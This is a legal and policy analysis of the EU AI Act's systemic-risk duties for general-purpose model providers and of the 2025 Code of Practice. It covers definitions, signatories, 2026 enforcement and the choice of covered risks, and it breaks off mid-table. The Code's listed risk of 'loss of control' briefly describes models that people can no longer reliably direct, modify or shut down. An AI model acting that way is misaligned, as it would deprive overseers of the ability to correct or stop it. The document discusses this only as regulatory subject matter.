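# Whether systemic-risk duties should go beyond the EU AI Act's definition and monitoring rules

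## The dispute and the legal text behind it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern products, such as software that sorts job applications or a chatbot that answers customers. One chapter concerns the large models those products are built on, and a few of its provisions put extra duties on the companies that make the most capable models. These duties address what the Act calls "systemic risk", which is roughly large-scale harm that arises from what the most advanced models can do.

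The provisions are short and leave a great deal open, and much of the dispute is over a few dozen words in them. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary Code of Practice that spells out the provisions, and a company that follows the Code can point to it as evidence that it obeys the law. Industry groups and some AI companies say the Code must not widen what counts as systemic risk or add monitoring that the Act does not require. Defenders of the Code reply that regulators need room to deal with capabilities that appear after a law is written, and some critics think the Code covers too little.

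### Models, systems and the second tier of duties

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial online copy (*EU AI Act*, 2024), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies regardless of how the company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

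Recital 97 of the AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems (a recital is an introductory paragraph that explains the purpose of an EU law and creates no duty by itself). In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model needs "further components, such as for example a user interface" to become a system. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models that OpenAI runs behind it are models. The same model can be used in a coding tool, a customer-service assistant and a hospital's letter-writing software, each from a different company. The "provider" of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

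The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. It sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or filtering CVs, and few or none for most other systems. Regulators can place a system on that scale only if they know what it is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the EU's legislators wrote separate rules for models.

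Those rules have two tiers. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk". Recital 114 of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024) says these duties apply whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product. The reason seems to be that a dangerous weakness in a model carries over into everything built on it, and the companies building on the model are badly placed to find the weakness because they did not train it. Recital 112 gives a more practical reason for dealing with providers early. Compliance measures may be harder to carry out once a company has released a model as open source.

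### What the Act means by systemic risk

The definition of systemic risk depends on the definition of "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64). A model has them if it equals or surpasses what has been "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Because the test compares models with each other and has no fixed score or list of dangerous skills, the threshold rises each time a developer releases a stronger model. The most advanced model will always meet it, however harmless, because it matches itself. "Recorded" probably means measured or observed, though the Act does not define it. In practice, the starting point is a presumption based on the amount of computation used in training.

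Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in one long sentence. Each phrase does separate work.

"Risk" has its own definition in Article 3(2): the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore count.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning that it has to come from what the most advanced models can do. The definition seems to exclude ordinary software faults and dangers that much weaker models pose to the same degree. How many dangers qualify depends on how strictly one reads "specific". Few do if the word means that only frontier capabilities create the risk, but many do if it is enough that those capabilities make a danger markedly worse.

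The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The definition mentions the market because the Act is internal-market legislation. The impact can come from the models' "reach", meaning how widely they spread, or from negative effects on public health or safety, public security, fundamental rights, or "the society as a whole". These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for harm to happen before treating it as a risk.

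Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies from a model's developer to the people who use the finished products. This covers a weakness that thousands of products inherit from the same model, but not a fault in one firm's chatbot.

A risk must meet all of these conditions, except that it needs only one of reach and negative effects. The definition does not name any concrete danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Its wording is also narrow in one place ("specific") and very broad in another ("the society as a whole"). Scholarship offers limited help in choosing between a narrow and a broad reading. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call systemic risk in AI a "critical but undertheorized challenge" and look for guidance to finance,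 climate change and cybersecurity, where the concept has already shaped regulation.

### The four duties of Article 55

A provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties under Article 55(1), on top of the ordinary ones:

- (a) Evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and a record of that testing.
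- (b) Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the development of the model, its release or its use.
- (c) Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
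- (d) Give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model as things to guard against.

Article 55 leaves out nearly all the practical detail, including how often a provider must repeat an assessment, who should do the testing, and how much risk is too much. The term "serious incident" also fits duty (c) awkwardly. That duty binds providers of *models*, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to, for instance, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

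The most important term absent from Article 55 is "post-market monitoring", meaning the collection of information about a product after its release. Article 3(25) defines a "post-market monitoring system" as something that providers of AI systems operate, and Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. The legislators therefore knew the term and applied it to a different group of companies than model providers. This is probably the best textual argument that the Code should not ask model providers to monitor their models after release.

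It is not conclusive, because duty (b) covers risks from the *use* of a model, and it is hard to see how a provider could assess those without looking at how people use it. Recital 114 also states that providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for example by "implementing post-market monitoring". A recital cannot create a duty, but a court can use it to interpret one. The safest reading is that the Act contains some continuing duty after release but does not specify its form.

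### The Code of Practice

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover these duties. According to a European Commission Q&A page, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and EU governments took part in the process. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting through three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

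The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover all providers of general-purpose models. The dispute is mainly about the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only providers with duties under Article 55. Providers that sign this chapter must always assess four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also commit to post-market monitoring. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

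| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Drafting process begins |
| November 2024 | First draft |
| December 2024 | Second draft |
| March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | First major amendment of the Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
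| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The final text came almost ten weeks after the deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Partly to make up for this, the AI Office promised signatories a lenient first year, in which it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and help them comply fully. That year ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

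### What changed in July 2026

A week before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The systemic-risk duties stayed in force on their original timetable, as a commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq (2026) also points out.

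The wording of those duties is also unchanged. In Article 3, the legislators changed only the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions about company size. They amended Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no edits to Articles 3(64) and 3(65).

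The legislators changed the Code's legal footing. Under the old Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now judges adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer grant general validity. The reason given in Recital 41 of the amendment is that codes of practice have only "limited legal effect".

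The legislators also rewrote part of Article 72, on post-market monitoring of high-risk systems, and replaced a planned binding template with guidance. They did not add monitoring to Article 55 or bar the Code from including it, although the Code had been public for a year. This silence is weak evidence for either side, but it means the argument is still about the 2024 text.

### The three positions

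Industry groups and the providers that side with them want the Code to stay within the Act. They argue that elected legislators set providers' duties, and that experts writing a voluntary document have no mandate to expand them. They can rely on the word "specific" in Article 3(65) and on the words missing from Article 55. The Commission does not contest the principle, and its own page states that the Code "does not impose obligations" and neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones. The disagreement is over whether that description is accurate.

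Defenders of the Code begin with how fast the technology changes. Legislators finished the Act in June 2024, and the models have changed a good deal since. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026). The Board judged that defensive efforts by single entities would be insufficient and called for a coordinated response that includes AI providers. It took no position on the Code, but its warning is the kind of development that defenders have in mind. If regulators could act only on dangers and methods named in the Act, they could do almost nothing, because Article 3(65) names no dangers and Article 55 names hardly any methods.

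Critics on the other side find the Code too narrow, mostly because only four risks are compulsory for every signatory. They too can cite the Act, since Article 3(65) names fundamental rights. When enforcement began, the Commission also said that threats to fundamental rights are among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, but these threats are not one of the Code's four specified risks.

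## What a code of practice can add to the law

The Code of Practice is voluntary and cannot create legal duties, but most of the large AI companies have signed it. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The pressure to sign comes from two provisions of the AI Act. Article 56 governs how a code is drawn up and what it covers, and Article 55(2) determines what a company gains by following one.

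### Who writes a code, and what it must cover

Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act in the closed final talks. Neither the Commission's original proposal nor the positions of the Parliament and the Council had included them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation of large models instead of untested binding rules, while the Parliament wanted requirements in the law itself. The result was a compromise, with a few short duties in the Act and a separate code that gives the details.

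Article 56 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to take part in drafting codes of practice, while civil society, academia and independent experts "may support the process". In 2024 and 2025 these roles were nearly reversed, with independent experts writing the text and providers commenting on it, although providers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Article 56 doesn't forbid this arrangement, but legislators don't seem to have had it in mind. It probably explains some of the bitterness in the industry statements, since the people who wrote the detailed rules were neither legislators nor the companies that would have to follow them.

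Paragraph 2 deals with content. The AI Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that a code covers "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including four listed issues. Points (a) and (b) concern technical documentation and the summary of training content. The other two concern systemic risk:

- Point (c) asks for the identification of the "type and nature" of the systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, where appropriate.
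- Point (d) asks for the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing those risks, including how providers document them. These must be proportionate to the risks and reflect their severity and probability. They must also take into account the ways in which risks may emerge along the value chain.

Point (c) answers the objection that the code's drafters had no authority to draw up a list of risks. Article 3(65) names no specific risks, so someone had to, and the legislators gave the drafters that job. Recital 116, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, confirms this by stating that codes should help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks. Neither text settles whether the drafters chose the right risks.

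Point (d) goes further than industry statements usually acknowledge. "Modalities" are practical arrangements, such as who does something, when and in what form. The reference to the value chain also matters, because some risks appear only after another company has built a product on the model, so a code that ignored everything after the model's release would have trouble meeting point (d). But the drafters only had to take those later risks "into account", which leaves open how much a provider must do about them.

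The words "at least" are harder to interpret. Defenders of the Code can read them as a minimum that drafters may exceed. Industry can reply that a code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so anything extra has no purpose. The text partly supports each side, since it sets a minimum for coverage but no maximum. Under paragraph 6, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, but Article 56 assigns nobody to check whether a code requires too much.

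Article 55(2) limits what a code can add, because it allows a provider to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with "the obligations set out in paragraph 1". The Code can lawfully include commitments that go further, and a company that signs has promised to keep them. But the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, and breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act does not infringe it. In practice, the Commission would still question a signatory that broke such a commitment, because it has announced that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code.

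Paragraphs 4 and 5 weaken two complaints about the code's second draft. Paragraph 4 provides for key performance indicators "as appropriate", but *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the draft for prescribing them, saying they would distract companies from real safety work. Paragraph 5 requires indicators and reporting commitments to "reflect differences in size and capacity". CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a trade association for large technology companies, nevertheless objected that the draft treated small and large developers differently, an idea it said the legislators had rejected. Both features have a basis in the Act, although this does not show that the draft got the details right.

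Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write binding common rules through an implementing act if the Code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. That possibility gave companies a reason to take part in a process they disliked. But the rules could only have concerned the "implementation" of Articles 53 and 55, so the Commission could not have used them to create a new duty either.

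### How much weight a recital carries

Some of the Code's commitments follow the recitals more closely than the articles. Recital 114, unlike Article 55, mentions monitoring after release and processes for accountability and governance. One version of the industry complaint is that the drafters turned explanatory remarks into obligations.

The EU Court of Justice has ruled many times on the force of recitals. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it held that a preamble "has no binding legal force", and that nobody can use it to depart from a law's actual provisions or to interpret them "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". The German company Milch-Kontor had exported cheese to Yugoslavia in January 1990, declared it as Gouda and received an EU export refund. Five years later the customs office demanded the money back, on the ground that the cheese was not commercial Gouda but a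 commodity for processing. One argument for excluding such cheese relied on a recital stating that the legislators had calculated refunds for cheese intended for direct consumption. Under the judgment, the cheese could still qualify for the refund if it fitted one of the product codes in the regulation itself.

So recitals can help a court choose between readings only where an article is open to more than one. Article 55(1)(b) does not say when risk assessment ends, so a court could use Recital 114 to find a continuing duty there without contradicting the wording. But the recital gives post-market monitoring only as an example of how a provider might keep assessing risks, so a provider that did so effectively by another method would also be acting in line with it.

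The Court's rule binds anyone who interprets the Act, but it does not limit what a voluntary text may contain, so the Code's drafters were free to borrow from recitals, company practice or aviation safety. The complaint becomes a legal one only if the Commission treats a commitment that comes from a recital as the minimum for every provider, including those that never signed the Code.

Lawyers are already interpreting the Code with the methods they use on legislation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret Commitment 8. Under that commitment, a signatory must divide four responsibilities among its staff and governing bodies: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study examines the ordinary meaning of the commitment's words, the surrounding text and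 related law, and the commitment's purpose. It also draws on general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. The study gives signatories a useful checklist, but its approach will not reassure companies worried that a voluntary document is hardening into law.

### What a signature is worth

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* describes three ways for a provider to show that it complies.

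A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gets a "presumption of conformity" for the obligations the standard covers. The authorities then presume that the company complies unless they can show otherwise. When the Code came out, no such standard existed for model providers, and the Commission had not yet asked for one.

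Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance". Signing the code is evidence of compliance, but the Commission still judges whether the provider has met its duties. Article 55(2) reserves the stronger benefit, a presumption of compliance, for harmonised standards. Some published guides get this wrong. The law firm UGGC Avocats, for example, tells providers in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication* that adherence to the Code should bring a "presumption of compliance".

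Under Article 55(2), a provider that neither follows an approved code of practice nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Those means must satisfy Article 55(1), but Article 55(2) does not require them to resemble the Code.

In July 2026 the legislators removed the approval procedure and general validity from Article 56(6), leaving only the assessment of adequacy, but they kept the reference to an "approved" code of practice in Article 55(2). The sensible reading is that a code counts as approved once that assessment is positive. The Commission had already taken this view in July 2025, and the AI Office and the Board published positive assessments of the Code on 1 August 2025.

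The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity, so non-signatories' right to choose their own way of showing compliance is safer than it was when most of the industry statements appeared. On one plausible reading of the old provision, a code with general validity would have become the only accepted way for any company to show compliance. Any requirements in the Code that went beyond the Act would then have applied even to companies that had refused to sign it.

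The benefits of signing are mostly practical. In an August 2025 statement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission promised signatories "reduced burden and increased legal certainty". They also had the lenient first year. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an early legal analysis of the drafting, points out that the Commission considers the commitments a company has made in a code when it sets a fine. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information, since the AI Office knows less about what they do.

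CCIA Europe drew the opposite conclusion. In its statement on the final text, it argued that signatories remain "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", because they take on measures that nobody else has to. The complaint has some logic. If the Code requires more than Article 55 does and signing gives no presumption of conformity, a company that signs does extra work and gains only goodwill. The argument assumes that the Code does require more, and that the Commission will accept less from companies that don't sign. So far no public decision has tested the second assumption.

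### Who signed and who refused

The Code had twenty-six initial signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared, that the company would not sign it. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Meta therefore has to satisfy the Commission by other means on every point the Code covers.

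xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported the safety part and regarded the copyright provisions as overreach. Article 56(7) allows a provider *without* systemic-risk models to limit itself to the commitments under Article 53, but the Act does not provide for a company that takes the systemic-risk chapter and leaves the rest. The Commission accepted the choice anyway, and told xAI to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

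Mistral and Google both signed the Code after criticizing it. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported at the start of July 2025 that more than 45 companies, including Mistral, had asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years, complaining that the delayed Code went beyond the law. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already called the Code unworkable. The final text appeared a week after that report.

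The complaint may still have been serious, because the drafters changed the text between the third draft and the final one, and a company may sign a document it finds excessive if refusing looks worse. The signatures do suggest that these companies found the final safety commitments tolerable. xAI's decision is better evidence of this because the company could choose among the chapters, and it rejected the copyright chapter as overreach but accepted the systemic-risk commitments in full. Meta is the only large developer known to have rejected the safety chapter, and Kaplan's short statement did not identify which measures he meant.

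### Fines and the first formal questions

A model provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which includes most of the companies that matter here. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. The Commission's resources are modest compared with these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. An office of that size would clearly benefit if companies all documented their work in the same way, as signatories of the Code do.

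The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, and Wright (2026) gives the same date in *AI Round-Up*. A law-firm article on Mondaq puts the requests on 29 August, but that must be wrong, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them on 26 August. The Euractiv report included an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests.

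Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), while Euractiv and Mondaq give that figure for the copyright questions alone. In an October interview with TVN24 (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*) and other outlets, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty had received questions on copyright. Her figures add up to roughly the 1 September total, so "more than 30" probably covers both groups. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms among the recipients. Virkkunen explained that some providers received no request because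 the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models against theft, which falls under Article 55(1)(d). The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Article 55 does not name the last three topics, but the Code addresses all of them in some form.

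A request for information is a preliminary step, and a regulator may ask about a practice without believing that the law requires it. Several recipients had signed the Code, so questions about their own commitments are unremarkable. It would be more telling if a non-signatory answered that it does no monitoring after release because Article 55 does not require it. There is no public sign of how the Commission would respond to such an answer, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

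The consequences of ignoring a request are not entirely clear either. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that a company that ignores the first request receives a second, and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. The Mondaq article, however, warns of fines for ignoring even one request. The Commission was still at the questioning stage in late November, when Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

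Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Article 55(2) refers instead to complying with the *obligations* another way. If Mätzler describes the Office's view accurately, the Office judges even companies that rejected the Code against it, and they can choose little more than the format of their paperwork. But this is one lawyer's paraphrase and may just be loosely worded. The Office's written reply to a non-signatory would settle the point.

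### What "beyond the Act" can mean

CCIA Europe has objected to scope creep at each stage of the Code's drafting, but its objections have changed. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), its response to the second draft, the association warned of an "undemocratic vehicle" that would overturn the legislative process. It accused the drafters of reviving ideas that legislators had rejected, above all compulsory third-party assessment. In spring 2025, *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, listed measures in the third draft that had "no legal basis in the AI Act". By July 2025 the association conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety chapter, but called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". It repeated that key measures in the Code exceeded the Act's scope, but its examples all came from the copyright chapter.

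Some of the Act's negotiators made the opposite complaint. They wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (March 2025) that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which "was never the intention". They too called this undemocratic. A code can neither add to the law nor subtract from it. If a risk meets the definition in Article 3(65), the provider must assess it even if the Code leaves it out. Signing the Code would only partly protect a company, because a signature carries no presumption of conformity.

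"Beyond the Act" covers three different accusations, and each has a different legal answer.

The Code may cover a kind of risk or model that the Act's definitions leave out. The Disruptive Competition Project gives the example of harmful manipulation, arguing that a provider cannot reasonably assess this risk for a model unless the Code ties it to instances of manipulation that are specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The argument relies on the word "specific" in Article 3(65). If it is correct, Article 56(2)(c) does not give the Code a basis for including the risk, because it covers only the identification of *systemic* risks, which must fit the Act's definition. The Commission could not then demand the assessment from a company that had not signed the Code.

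**A new duty with no basis in Article 55.** Here the risk is within the Act, but the Code includes a measure that none of the four duties covers. The same blog post objects to requirements that apply while a company is still developing a model, since many such models never reach the market. The objection has some merit because Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. But Article 55(1)(b) explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a company can hardly assess those if it starts only on release day. The objection is therefore sound for models that a company abandons but weak for those it goes on to sell. Critics of monitoring after release likewise argue that it adds a duty with no basis in Article 55.

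Where the Act requires a result but leaves the method open, the Code prescribes how to reach it. For example, the third draft contained detailed measures on how to set up model-evaluation teams, whereas Article 55(1)(a) only requires evaluation with state-of-the-art protocols and tools. Of the three accusations, the claim that the Code has no legal basis for prescribing methods is the weakest, because Article 56(2)(d) asks a code for measures and procedures. A code that only repeated Article 55 would be useless to the companies it is meant to help. The better objection is that a particular method is too burdensome for what it achieves. That objection also has a basis in point (d), which requires the measures to be proportionate. A provider can also stay outside the Code and use its own method, provided the Commission judges that method by the Act.

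The hard cases are measures where the two sides disagree about whether the Code adds a duty or carries out an existing one. CCIA Europe treats assessment by outside evaluators as a new duty that legislators voted down, while a defender of the Code can describe it as one way to carry out the evaluation that Article 55(1)(a) already requires. The same disagreement could arise over monitoring after release.

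## Which risks count as systemic

The claim that the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers risks outside the Act can be checked by comparing the Act's definition of systemic risk with the Code's procedure for applying it. The definition, in Article 3(65), names no dangers. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, written by the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns it into a list of dangers that a company must assess. The procedure is in Measures 2.1 and 2.2, and most of the substance is in Appendix 1.

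### Two routes onto the list

Measure 2.1 has an open route and a closed one, and signatories must use both.

On the open route, the company begins by identifying for itself the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. Appendix 1.1 sets out five types to consider, all taken from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, critical infrastructure, privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. The company must also take account of general research, what it knows about its own model and similar ones (including what it learns after release), and relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's panel of independent scientists.

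The company then examines each candidate. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: fourteen capabilities, ten "propensities" (tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as making things up) and thirteen other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users. The company uses this analysis to decide which candidates are systemic risks, and drops the others.

The closed route leaves the company no such decision. Every signatory must include the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever its own search turns up:

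- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to design or obtain a weapon.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone to distort, on purpose, what people believe or do, whether the targets are the public at large or a few people with important decisions to make.

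Measure 2.2 applies equally to risks from both routes. For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios that describe how the harm could occur. A scenario for cyber offence might involve a criminal group with little technical skill that uses the model to find an unpatched flaw in hospital software. The signatory decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It then analyses each risk and determines whether it is acceptable. The main difference between the routes is that the drafters selected four risks, while each signatory selects any others.

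### Three tests from the Act

A company on the open route needs a way to tell a systemic risk from an ordinary one. Appendix 1.2.1 gives it three "essential characteristics":

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market.
3. That impact can be propagated at scale across the value chain.

The drafters split Article 3(65) into parts and cited it after each one. They added nothing of their own here, but they also didn't explain the difficult words.

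Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics": a risk may increase with a model's capabilities, increase with its reach, materialise quickly, set off chain reactions, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm. These inform the company's judgement but can't replace an essential characteristic, so a fast-moving, irreversible danger unrelated to high-impact capabilities still doesn't count as systemic.

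One of the six, "the risk increases with model capabilities", is relevant to the dispute because the drafters listed it separately from "the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities". This suggests they thought a danger could grow as models improve without being specific to the most advanced ones. If so, the Code somewhat favours a strict reading of "specific". This is only a hint, though, because drafters often repeat themselves, and one would also expect risks at the frontier to increase with capabilities.

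Under recital (i) of the Code, signatories also interpret Appendix 1 "in good faith in light of" the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. Where the appendix is ambiguous, the Act's definition therefore prevails. For example, if a company and the AI Office disagreed about whether "the environment", one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, covers the electricity a model uses, they would have to ask whether that harm is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It probably isn't, since a large, mediocre model uses electricity too.

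The same recital also calls for "purposive interpretation" to keep the chapter effective and future-proof. Such wording worries companies, but the recital concerns how to read the Code and does not change the Act's definition.

### An easy case and a hard one

Cyber offence is only partly specific to high-impact capabilities. Much older models can write a convincing phishing email, but finding unknown flaws in a large, widely used program and combining them into a working attack takes far more ability, and a better model leaves less for the attacker to do. Appendix 1.4 reflects this difference by concentrating on "large-scale sophisticated" attacks and on models that significantly lower the barriers to entry. Human experts can do the same work, but this doesn't affect whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because Article 3(64) compares models with other models.

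The market impact is also clear, because an attack that stops payments or closes hospitals in several countries would disrupt trade and threaten public security. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board warned of systemic cyber risk from frontier models. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, criticises the list of risks but accepts this one. Its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) calls cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks and one that developers can measure and mitigate.

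Even the easiest case, an attack on a power grid, meets the third characteristic only on a slightly generous reading of "propagated at scale across the value chain". The capability spreads down the value chain, but the attack itself does not. Many products use the same model, and someone who gets around its safeguards in one may be able to do the same in others. Biological weapons require the same generous reading.

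Discriminatory bias is nearly the opposite case. If a model gives lower marks to job applicants whose writing shows traces of a minority dialect, and dozens of recruitment tools run on that model, every one of them inherits the bias, so the third characteristic fits. The second is plausible too. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights, and if most large employers use tools built on the same few models, the same people could be rejected by many of them.

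Whether the bias counts as a systemic risk then depends on whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading it is not, because weak and outdated models are biased too. A company that took this view would remove bias from its list of systemic risks and could defend the decision with the plain words of the Act.

There are two arguments for the opposite view. The first is that advanced capabilities make the problem worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, makes this case in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It cites research in which larger models could understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is useful evidence that bias doesn't simply disappear as models improve. But the research covers one American dialect and models from early 2024 or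 before, and it compares models by size, which isn't the same as capability.

The second argument concerns what people trust a model to do. Hugging Face made it in *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024). One of its examples of a high-impact capability is a system marketed as able to summarise a person's whole history and legal situation well enough to assign unemployment benefits. On this view, the bias may be old, but the harm depends on the capability because nobody would trust a weak model with that decision.

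The second argument seems stronger, but if it is enough that people rely more on capable models, almost any fault becomes "specific to high-impact capabilities". An intermediate reading, which would cover only dangers that advanced capabilities make markedly worse, would probably include some forms of bias and exclude others. The Code leaves the company to choose between these readings.

Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act leaves key decisions about what counts as systemic risk to private companies and uses the term as a stand-in for uncertainty about what the models will do. He also notes that threats to democracy and fundamental rights are more abstract and harder to quantify than threats to infrastructure. This helps explain why a company that has to choose which risks to include would rather leave out threats to democracy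 and rights.

### How the list changed

The four specified risks remained after four rounds of drafting. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), also written by the independent experts, listed six.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may" identify more |
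| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories commit to considering them |
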